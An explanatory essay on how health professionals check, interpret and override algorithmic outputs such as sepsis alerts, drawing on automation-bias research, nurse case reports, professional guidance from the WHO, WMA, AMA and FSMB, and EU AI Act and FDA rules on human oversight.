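# Checking, interpreting and rejecting algorithmic outputs in professional practice

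## What does it mean to verify, contextualise and reject an algorithmic output?

Algorithmic outputs are the alerts, scores, classifications, recommendations and texts that software produces for a professional to use in a particular case. A nurse may see a warning about a patient, a social worker a risk score for a family, and a lawyer a draft brief. In medicine, software that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care is called a clinical decision support system. Some of these systems apply a few fixed rules, others use statistical models fitted to past patients' records, and newer ones use language models that write text. All of them make mistakes, and none has every fact about the person concerned. Professional bodies and regulators therefore commonly ask practitioners, meaning licensed or otherwise accountable professionals, to check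 the output, judge it against the case and reject it where necessary.

Verifying an output means checking whether it is correct, using evidence other than the output itself. Contextualising it means judging what it means for a particular person and setting, including facts the system did not have. Overriding or rejecting it means changing, refusing or disregarding it and acting on one's own judgment. All three are part of human oversight, the wider set of arrangements by which people understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient works in real time, while developers watch for declining accuracy across many patients and compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts.

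### One alert, three acts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own tissues and organs. It can look like other illnesses, but early antibiotics improve the odds of survival. Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues (2024), in *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, put UK deaths from sepsis at about 48,500 a year. Hospitals have therefore built sepsis alerts into their electronic records. Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, describe the alert made by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic record systems. Epic fitted a statistical formula to about 405,000 past patient encounters. The software applies this formula to a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other entries, and shows the clinician an on-screen alert when the result meets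 set criteria.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how the nurse Adam Hart responded to a sepsis alert in the emergency department of a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman had just arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. Because of the alert, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

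Verifying that alert would have meant checking whether the woman had sepsis. An emergency consultant in England described the routine to Lazzarino and colleagues: open the observation chart, work out which readings set off the alert, and see whether they match the patient's condition. Hart's objection was about context. The woman may well have had sepsis, but a standard treatment for it was dangerous for her because her kidneys could not clear the fluid. He rejected the order that the protocol had attached to the alert, not the alert itself, so a more accurate alert would not have helped her.

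An output can also be correct but useless. Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed ten nurses and resident doctors at a Chicago hospital, who said they dismissed sepsis alerts for patients the team was already evaluating for sepsis because the alerts added nothing. A wrong output can be harmless, for example when a false alert comes up for a patient whose nurse is already at the bedside and can see that nothing is wrong. False alerts can do more harm when there are many of them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that he estimated about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required staff to evaluate each one, he said, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk.

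Verification also assumes a firm standard to check against. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses software that classifies cells in bone marrow samples. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, depends partly on whether plasma cells of a single abnormal line make up at least 10% of the marrow, and experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count. If the model gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being something else, but the screen shows only the more likely label, a specialist who checks the cell may only be adding a second opinion. Gitau argues that "correct" in such cases means agreement with a professional standard that is itself open to interpretation, and that a model can score well against that standard and still be of little clinical use.

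### The forms an output takes

What a practitioner must do to reject an output depends a good deal on its form, particularly on what happens if they do nothing.

Lazzarino and colleagues describe several designs of alert. A passive alert appears in a row of the patient list without interrupting anyone, so a practitioner rejects it by carrying on. A soft-stop alert pops up and stays until the user enters a response, often from a menu. A hard-stop alert either blocks the user altogether or requires approval from a third party, such as a senior doctor, before the user can proceed. Depending on the design, rejecting the same warning can take no action at all, a click, or a telephone call to someone busy.

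A practitioner rejects a medication alert by leaving the prescription unchanged. The study *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* also counts an override when a doctor complies at first but enters the identical prescription within 48 hours. Both definitions are based on conduct, so a doctor who considered the warning and one who dismissed it unread produce the same log entry.

A risk score contains no instruction, so a practitioner rejects it by giving it little or no weight, for instance by seeing a patient sooner than the score suggests. An image finding is more definite. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that highlights suspect regions on a head scan and attaches a probability of bleeding. The radiologist rejects the finding by reading the scan differently and reporting that reading. She may also have to reject the tool's output when it has highlighted nothing.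 A recommendation names a course of action, and the practitioner rejects it by choosing another.

Drafts and prepared orders are closer to finished work. Some hospitals use software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. The doctor rejects part of that note by editing it, perhaps to remove one false sentence among thirty true ones, and any false sentence the doctor misses goes into the record under the doctor's name. A prepared order for a test or a drug needs only confirmation, and the practitioner rejects it by cancelling or changing it. The clinicians in Chicago liked being able to order laboratory tests directly from the sepsis alert, but this also makes it quicker to agree with the alert than to investigate further. The most automated systems act with little human input. Scientific American mentions software that can adjust a patient's oxygen flow or reorder an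 emergency department's queue. To reject such an output, someone has to notice an action already under way and stop or reverse it.

### Automation bias

People who work with automated aids tend to accept an output despite contrary evidence, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. Psychologists call this automation bias, an idea that comes from the study of aircraft cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots in simulated flights in the 1990s, attributed it to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. They called following a wrong prompt an error of commission, and failing to act because no prompt came an error of omission.

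Skitka's *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes the experiment that showed both most clearly. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and reported their position. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that called for action and gave directives that the instruments contradicted on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

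The students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. They underestimated its reliability, guessing that it gave correct directives 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but still followed its incorrect directives. However, the students who made the most errors tended to believe that the aid improved their accuracy and relieved them of responsibility for the task.

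These participants were undergraduates using a desktop computer, but pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today (2000) reported that virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. Asked afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they evidently knew that they should check but did not. In a second experiment, Skitka told some students that they must verify every directive, and added the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen for half of the participants. Neither measure reduced omission or commission errors. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change omission errors.

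In a sepsis case, a clinician makes an error of commission by giving fluids because of an alert when the patient's condition is a reason not to. A clinician makes an error of omission by failing to suspect sepsis in a patient who is clearly getting worse because no alert has appeared. A right to override does little to prevent errors of omission, since there is no output to reject.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias, a distinction that cuts across the previous one. In weak automation bias, the user never consults the contrary evidence, although it is within easy reach. In strong automation bias, the user is aware of the evidence and defers to the system anyway. The weak form is a failure to verify, while the strong form is a failure to reject, which more checking would not fix. The paper also argues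 that an error made under an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias, because the operator never had a fair chance to check. That seems right, since a nurse with too many patients and a nurse who could not be bothered to check may make the same mistake without being equally to blame.

Researchers first described this tendency in people using cockpit systems, and later studies have measured it in clinicians using AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

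### Ignoring good advice

The opposite error is to reject a correct output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that human-factors researchers have called this "disuse" since the 1990s, and relying too much "misuse". People may overrate their own ability or lose faith in a system after seeing it err. The habit of avoiding algorithmic advice even when it is accurate is called algorithm aversion. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust them.

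In sepsis care, disuse of alerts can delay treatment. The American Medical Association (AMA) reported that when clinicians confirmed an alert from a system called TREWS within three hours, patients who did have sepsis got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner at the median. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they did not randomly assign clinicians to confirm early or late, and clinicians may have confirmed the clearer cases faster. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alerts in emergency departments were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. This is also an association, and the systems varied in accuracy. Still, these findings make habitually dismissing all alerts look dangerous.

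The goal, then, is appropriate reliance, which means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition with two parts, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and the ability to act on the difference. A count of overrides measures neither, because ward staff who reject nine alerts in ten may be careless or may be working with a very poor alert.

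### Permission, means and penalty

Permission to reject an output, the means to know when to reject it, and the ability to reject it without penalty are separate, and a practitioner can have any of them without the others. Permission depends on whether law, policy or a supervisor allows the practitioner to depart from the output, alone or with someone's approval. The means include time, skill, access to the patient and the records, and some indication of why the output appeared. Whether a practitioner can reject without penalty depends on what happens afterwards, especially if the practitioner turns out to have been wrong. A hospital's announcement that its clinicians are free to reject any output may therefore change little if they lack the means or expect to be penalised.

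*Nurses vs. AI*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a 2023 case reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which an alert indicated that a patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, had sepsis. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was mistaken. She drew his blood, at some risk of infecting him, and the test was negative. The medical centre said that the protocol was only a recommendation and that nurses faced no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breached standards of care. If so, Beebe had more freedom than she thought, but her patient did not benefit from it because she acted on the rules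 as she understood them.

Others shared her understanding. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them towards choices they believed were not in their patients' interest. Of those, 17% said they were free to override it, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union has a stake in the matter, and the nurses were reporting what they believe the rules are, which may differ from the actual rules. But their beliefs probably predict what happens at the bedside better than the rules do.

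Beebe knew her patient but had only partial means of judging the alert, of which she said, "I can't know why." The staff whom Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed had the same trouble with the Epic system, which did not make clear why an alert had fired and did not let them reopen it once they had closed it. Nurses then had little evidence to show the doctor whose agreement they needed. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that this problem is general, and that requiring a person to approve each output before it takes effect mostly provides reassurance, because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from really questioning what they approve. Gaube and colleagues say that to intervene, people must both understand that action is needed and have the control to take it. They warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power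 to prevent it.

Hart, in Nevada, could check the output because the catheter was in plain view. He did not have the charge nurse's permission to reject it, and his refusal at first seemed defiant. It stood because a doctor happened to overhear.

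## What does health guidance ask of the practitioner?

Hart and Beebe worked under their hospitals' rules, but international bodies, professional associations and regulators have also published guidance on how practitioners should treat AI outputs. Little of it is binding, though some of its authors have power over the practitioners it is meant for. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the report from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has no legal force, but the federation represents 71 American boards that regulate how doctors use AI. A doctor whose use of AI goes wrong may therefore have to explain it to people who helped write the advice.

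### The WHO and "human warranty"

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its main guidance on AI in 2021. The International Telecommunication Union, another United Nations agency, issued an edition of it in 2022 as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. The first of the guidance's six principles is to protect human autonomy, which means that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". The WHO suggests that people might decide whether to use AI for a particular decision, vary how much discretion they keep, or build systems that rank several options instead of giving one. A ranked list requires a doctor to choose a treatment rather than merely agree to the only one shown.

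The WHO allows the amount of oversight to vary with the risk but says it should always be "meaningful", which it says includes effective, transparent monitoring of human values and moral considerations. An ethics committee could use that definition, but it is little help to a nurse looking at an alert.

Under a separate principle, on responsibility, the WHO recommends "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate a system during development and use, at points of supervision that professionals, patients and designers have agreed on. The aim is for the system to remain medically effective, open to questioning and ethically responsible as it continues to learn. Regulators or other supervisory authorities should ultimately validate this work.

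The phrase translates *garantie humaine*, an idea that David Gruson put forward in France. He founded an initiative called Ethik IA to guarantee human oversight of health algorithms, according to the record of his hearing before the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The initiative sought a middle course between overprotection and deregulation. *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation* (2018) describes the opinion that France's national ethics committee issued at the end of that year as an important step towards recognising the idea. Gruson was also an observer on the WHO's expert group, which may be how the term got into the WHO's guidance.

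Human warranty can identify recurring errors that case-by-case review would miss. If Beebe was right about the sepsis algorithm and leukaemia, other nurses on cancer wards would meet the same false alert, and each would have to reject it separately. A panel reviewing several months of alerts could see the pattern and ask the developer to correct the algorithm. Patients on the panel could describe what the unnecessary blood tests had been like.

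French law seems to have taken up only part of this. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reports that article 17 of the bioethics law added human warranty to the public health code. But the duties it describes fall on the individual professional, who must tell the patient that a device uses AI and must have access to the patient's data and the results. *IA et Santé* (2024), from the think tank Terra Nova, proposed that "human guarantee colleges" become general practice, so they were presumably not yet common. A resolution submitted to the AMA in April 2026 called for similar regular meetings, as often as weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations.

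The WHO returned to the subject in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which covers large multimodal models, the generative systems that can work with text, images and other kinds of data. CGTN Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* reports the WHO's warning that automation bias could lead professionals and patients to overlook errors or delegate improperly. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) also lists the degradation of physicians' skills as a risk, which matters for review because a doctor who can no longer make a diagnosis alone is poorly placed to check one.

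### Who must review

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, sets the firmest requirement. Its October 2025 statement narrows "human in the loop", in which a person approves each output, to "physician in the loop" (WMA, 2025). A licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review all AI outputs and retain final authority over them before they affect clinical care. When a team provides care, the other professionals should be "adequately consulted", but the physician keeps ultimate clinical responsibility.

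Applied literally, this rule would require a doctor to review every sepsis alert before a nurse acted on it. Hart's patient in Nevada would then automatically have had a doctor's attention. But the review would take time when early treatment matters, and the rule would give nurses no authority of their own, which is how Beebe already understood her position. Elsewhere in the statement, the WMA accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability, but it does not explain how this fits with requiring a physician to review all outputs.

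The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted new policies in June 2026. It describes AI as an assistive tool that should not make decisions autonomously. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that AMA delegates also told it to campaign for laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to fit into a physician-led team and "be used at the direction of the treating physician". This is looser than the WMA's rule, since a doctor can direct the use of a tool without seeing every output. The AMA is stricter about insurers. It opposes replacing physician review with AI when an insurer decides whether to pay for care, and it wants the reviewing physician to have appropriate expertise.

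Both associations represent doctors, and both put a doctor in charge. There are good clinical reasons for that, but a nurses' or pharmacists' association might have assigned responsibility differently.

A draft guide by France's national health authority and data protection authority gives the task of reviewing algorithmic outputs to whichever professional is looking after the patient. The consultation period was 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), a notice from the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP). In *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*, Renner, Valois and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the reviewer must be directly involved in the care or could be an outsider, what specialty the reviewer should have, and when the review should take place.

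The Medical Protection Society (MPS) supports doctors facing complaints and claims. Its foundation published a white paper with the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and the Improvement Academy in Bradford. Hitzeroth (2026), in *AI*, summarises the advice that practitioners should use AI tools only in areas where they already have expertise. Where their knowledge is limited, they should ask a human colleague who knows the area and can oversee the tool. This is sound advice, because someone who knows little about a subject will struggle to notice a wrong answer. However, Hitzeroth is writing for doctors in South Africa, where he says public health systems are short of staff. Many clinics may have no such colleague, and may be using the AI tool for that reason.

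### What counts as review

The American medical boards ask the most of practitioners. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) treats failure to apply human judgment to any AI output as a violation of a physician's professional duties. A physician who follows a recommendation should be ready to explain why. Following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care (the level of care a competent doctor would provide), "no matter how positive the outcome may be". The rule is demanding, and I think it is useful because doctors must be able to justify agreeing with the AI.

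The two choices still place slightly different demands on the physician. One who follows the output must be prepared to explain why, while one who departs from it should write down the reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly. The federation also expects the record to show how the physician used any result the tool produced, so a physician cannot simply ignore an output.

The FSMB wants physicians to know about a tool's design, training data and outputs so that they can judge its reliability. It recognises that some algorithms are too complex for people to follow and does not want to ban them. The physician should still offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output and explain why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care. A doctor can usually justify that decision from the patient's own history and test results, but interpreting how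 the tool reached its output is much harder. The Chicago clinicians who could not see why a sepsis alert had fired would have had to guess. In the ITU edition of its guidance, the WHO similarly expects clinicians to understand a system's data and variables well enough to explain its principles to colleagues, patients and families, but it also asks health ministries to specify what information clinicians need to judge a result independently.

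Other instructions are much shorter. Pujari (2026), an entry in a WHO catalogue of AI uses, permits AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment but forbids relying on it alone. Its practical instruction, "Cross-check the output", does not specify what to check the output against or how thoroughly.

In their guide, Renner and colleagues define human control as supervision by a professional who can understand, verify, correct or contradict the result, and they acknowledge that no standard yet exists for carrying it out. They recommend reviewing every output when the decision has a large effect on care, such as leading to an invasive procedure. For non-clinical uses, they accept lighter review aimed at sensitive or risky cases. Many outputs, such as a suggestion to repeat a routine blood test, fall between these two. A professional must still supervise the resulting decision, but they do not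 specify how closely. They ask each institution to write protocols that set alert thresholds and assign responsibilities, and suggest that specialist medical societies could help.

A requirement for human review can mean very little if it does not describe the review. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* cites reporting by ProPublica that tools at the insurer Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months, with an average of 1.2 seconds of review per claim. A rule that only requires review might allow this.

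Even a conscientious reviewer may not recognise an error. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the ten bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England, held a workshop on AI in February 2026. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) records that one participant asked how professionals would know if something was wrong. Another thought that users had to be better than the AI to judge whether it was correct. That standard would rule out any system that outperforms its users, which is the kind hospitals most want to buy. The MPS's requirement of existing expertise is more workable, because a person can often spot a mistake in work they could not have done as well themselves. But neither requirement specifies which evidence a practitioner should consult first or when to stop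 checking.

### When practitioner and system disagree

Suppose a system recommends one of two accepted drugs, and the doctor thinks the other would suit the patient slightly better. The guidance conflicts on what she should do. According to the FSMB, a physician's reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the recommendation would not uphold the standard of care. Both drugs meet that standard, so she would not have that reason here. But the MPS white paper, as Hitzeroth reports it, advises practitioners to feel confident in rejecting an output they believe is wrong "or even suboptimal for the patient".

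The word "generally" in the federation's guidance gives American doctors some discretion, and a board would be unlikely to punish a doctor for choosing the better of two good drugs. But a cautious doctor could still conclude from the wording that agreeing with the output is safer. To prevent this, the white paper tells practitioners to resist deferring to an output to avoid blame, and not to treat AI as they would a senior colleague. It also recommends that health care organisations state in their policies that clinicians need not defer when they disagree. The white paper's rule is better because a patient is entitled to more than the minimum acceptable treatment. However, it assumes that the doctor's preferred treatment is the better one, and a right to reject outputs cannot guarantee that.

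The white paper builds on Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a research project funded by the MPS Foundation. Researchers in medicine, AI, human-computer interaction, law, ethics and safety science evaluated different roles that AI could play. Some tools only provided information, others made recommendations to the clinician, and others dealt directly with patients outside the consultation. The findings Hitzeroth describes are mostly about design. Clinicians need enough information to trust a tool, but reading too much takes time away from the patient. These findings support the paper's call to involve clinicians in designing the tools. They give weaker support to the advice on rejection, which would need evidence about whether clinicians reject the right outputs.

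Renner and colleagues recommend that institutions explicitly guarantee practitioners' freedom to decide and, where necessary, set up a procedure for disagreements with the system. The practitioner may have to record the decision and the medical or human reasons for it in the patient's file. The institution can then collect these cases and look for biases in the system, which brings back some of the collective supervision in Gruson's idea. However, the procedure deals with disagreements between a person and a system, whereas Hart's dispute was with a charge nurse who wanted to follow the protocol.

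Records of disagreement can also be used against the people who make them. The WMA wants patients and clinicians to be able to question, review or override AI recommendations, and wants institutions to track how recommendations relate to final clinical decisions. Such tracking would show how often each doctor overrides the AI. The WMA notes that AI systems already capture clinicians' keystrokes, voice recordings and prescribing patterns, and it opposes using such data to penalise clinicians or set unrealistic quotas. It would require explicit consent for any use beyond direct patient care or feedback the clinician has requested. This is among the most practical protections in the guidance, because doctors who expect their managers to count overrides have a reason to make fewer of them. But the WMA cannot enforce it, and a medical board investigating a complaint would want to see the same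 records.

### Who supplies the time and training

The documents differ on the duty to train. The FSMB expects physicians to take accredited courses regularly. The white paper advises practitioners to ask for training on the tools they have to use, covering each tool's scope, limitations and decision thresholds, how its developers trained it and how it reaches its outputs. Henry reports that the AMA "highly recommended" training before doctors use AI in medical records, which is weaker than a requirement.

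The WMA places more of the burden on employers. It wants health care organisations to provide continuing education, simulation practice and periodic exercises to maintain skills, so that clinicians can override a system and do essential tasks without it. It also opposes making AI use a condition of a doctor's licence or payment. Hitzeroth reports that the 2026 guidelines from South Africa's medical council, known as Booklet 20, warn of the erosion of clinical skills, over-reliance and automation bias.

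Time receives less attention than training, although checking is impossible without it. The PSA workshop discussed it most directly. According to Smith and colleagues, participants feared that employers would press professionals to use AI for efficiency and then fill the time saved with more patients, leaving too little for checking. One group suggested that regulators' guidance could help professionals resist this pressure, since they could show it to employers when asking for time to check. Others wanted protected working hours for training, though one participant objected that more training would add to existing workloads.

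The workshop brought together service users, regulators and a few others, but no professionals who use AI, because a separate government commission was consulting them. Its report records the discussion and has no standing as guidance. It still matters that regulators shared these concerns, because they judge practitioners when something goes wrong. The report warns against "moral crumple zones", where the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for a system they did not control.

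British regulators have so far published little guidance specific to AI. Smith and colleagues describe the existing guidance as limited and aimed at a few disciplines, citing an online resource from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, and the Society of Radiographers' standards. Some of their participants thought that existing professional standards already covered AI and that regulators should help people apply them. One, whose organisation had published its own AI guidance, said the organisation does not always have the expertise to tell practitioners how to follow a standard in practice, so it refers those who ask to other authorities.

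## How do regulators build human oversight into AI products and decisions?

Legislators have concentrated on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them, whereas professional guidance mostly tells practitioners how to behave. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a condition of selling certain systems. American device law exempts some clinical software from regulation if a clinician can review the basis of its recommendations. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people extra rights when no person had a real part in a decision about them. Under device law and data protection law, human review can therefore free a company from other obligations, which gives it a reason to overstate how much review takes place.

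### The five abilities in Article 14

The EU's 2024 AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in many medical devices and AI for certain sensitive tasks, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. A developer cannot avoid this classification by promising that a doctor will check every output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for.

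Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*, lists five abilities that people assigned to oversight must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The people overseeing an AI system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. For example, a nurse using a sepsis alert might need to know whether the developer had tested it on patients with leukaemia. The compliance guide *EU AI Act human oversight* describes a typical failure in which the system records anomalies in a log that the person making the decision never sees.

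The people overseeing an AI product must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is an odd requirement for a product, because a developer can only encourage awareness in the user. The guide suggests showing how confident the system is and adding an extra step before consequential actions. Warnings alone may do little, since explaining automation bias to the students in Skitka's study did not reduce their errors of omission.

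Human overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. The bone marrow software that Gitau discusses would probably fail this requirement if it did not show the specialist which cells were borderline. Explanations can also fail by assuming knowledge that ward staff lack, so the guide recommends testing them with their intended users.

Article 14 comes closest to a right of rejection in the ability to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The guide counts an override that requires escalation, for example to a doctor, as a failure. Even so, these rules might not have helped Beebe had she worked in Europe, because Article 14 gives this ability only to the people whom the organisation assigns to oversight. A hospital could assign its doctors, which would leave the nurse who receives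 the alert no freer than before.

Lastly, overseers must be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or similar control, so that it halts in a safe state. This matters most for systems that act on their own. For example, a patient still needs oxygen after a nurse stops the software adjusting the flow, so the developer has to decide what the machine should do next and test that it does so.

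Article 14 concerns what people are able to do. It does not require anyone to check a particular output, such as a diagnosis, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

### What falls to the hospital

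A developer can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The developer of a sepsis alert might build in a display of the readings behind each alert, and specify that a nurse with sepsis training should examine the patient before starting treatment.

Article 26 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the duties of deployers such as hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system's performance. If the system appears to present a risk, the hospital must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

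The word "authority" would have helped Hart in his dispute with the charge nurse. "Support" could include time for checking, but the Act sets no minimum and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A hospital might therefore comply on paper by assigning oversight to a nurse who has ten other patients.

The EU has also weakened a related duty in Article 4 of the AI Act, which used to require developers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, requires them only to take measures to support the development of "AI literacy", and they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it in any individual. The regulation's preamble cites the burden on smaller companies. Article 26 still requires trained people for high-risk systems, but it does not apply yet.

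### Later dates and missing guidelines

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed sensitive uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The European Union said it postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

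The regulation otherwise left medical devices and laboratory diagnostics where they were in the Act, although it moved machinery to a part where product law takes over most of the requirements. The independent bodies that assess devices before sale will therefore also have to assess high-risk ones against Article 14.

A new clause requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act because product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission could therefore reduce what Article 14 requires of device developers, while a hospital's duties under Article 26 would stay the same.

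Older systems are largely exempt. If a developer puts a device on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling new units of the same model, and neither the developer nor the hospital has to comply unless the design changes significantly. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. This deadline may cover some public hospitals, if they count as public authorities, but a private hospital could still be using an exempt sepsis alert well into the 2030s.

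In mid-2026 developers still had no official guidance on how to comply with Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help a developer work out whether its system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that these drafts appeared in May, although they were due by 2 February, and that guidance on the duties themselves would follow. The amending regulation sets no date for the expected guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, but it sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on applying the Act alongside product law.

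### Independent review as a way out of US device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can count as one. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The software must meet four criteria:

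1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses and test results.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The guidance recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show the facts that mattered for each patient and point out any missing or unexpected data.

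Two examples in the version that the FDA (2026) reissued on 29 January illustrate the distinction. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. The other ranks depression treatments in the same way. Neither is for urgent decisions, and both identify the facts they take from the patient's record.

The chemotherapy program passes because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, the reasons for the ranking, and the drugs' warnings and contraindications, and picks out the studies that best match the patient. If a drug ranks first because of trials in much younger people, an oncologist treating a frail 80-year-old can see that and discount the ranking. The depression program does not supply the full reports, pick out the studies that fit the patient, or show the warnings. The FDA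 treats it as a device because it fails the fourth criterion alone, though nothing in the example suggests that its rankings are less accurate.

The FDA regulates a sepsis alert as a medical device, however good its explanations are. It reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that a program predicting a patient's risk of future heart trouble can avoid device regulation, unless it predicts that risk for the next 24 hours.

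The fourth criterion applies only to developers who want to stay outside device regulation. Developers of devices, including sepsis alerts like the one whose reasoning Beebe could not see, do not have to meet it, though they must satisfy the FDA in other ways and the agency may look at instructions and usability. The rule that a clinician must be able to review the basis of a recommendation is therefore firmest for unhurried decisions, where clinicians can most easily look things up for themselves.

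The 2026 revision also relaxed the treatment of single recommendations. Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) reports that under the 2022 version, only software offering a list of options could avoid regulation. Critics said this forced developers to invent choices where clinical guidelines recommended only one. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic. The change is reasonable where there is only one good option, but the developer is the first to judge that, and a single recommendation, unlike the WHO's ranked lists, would not prompt the doctor to compare treatments.

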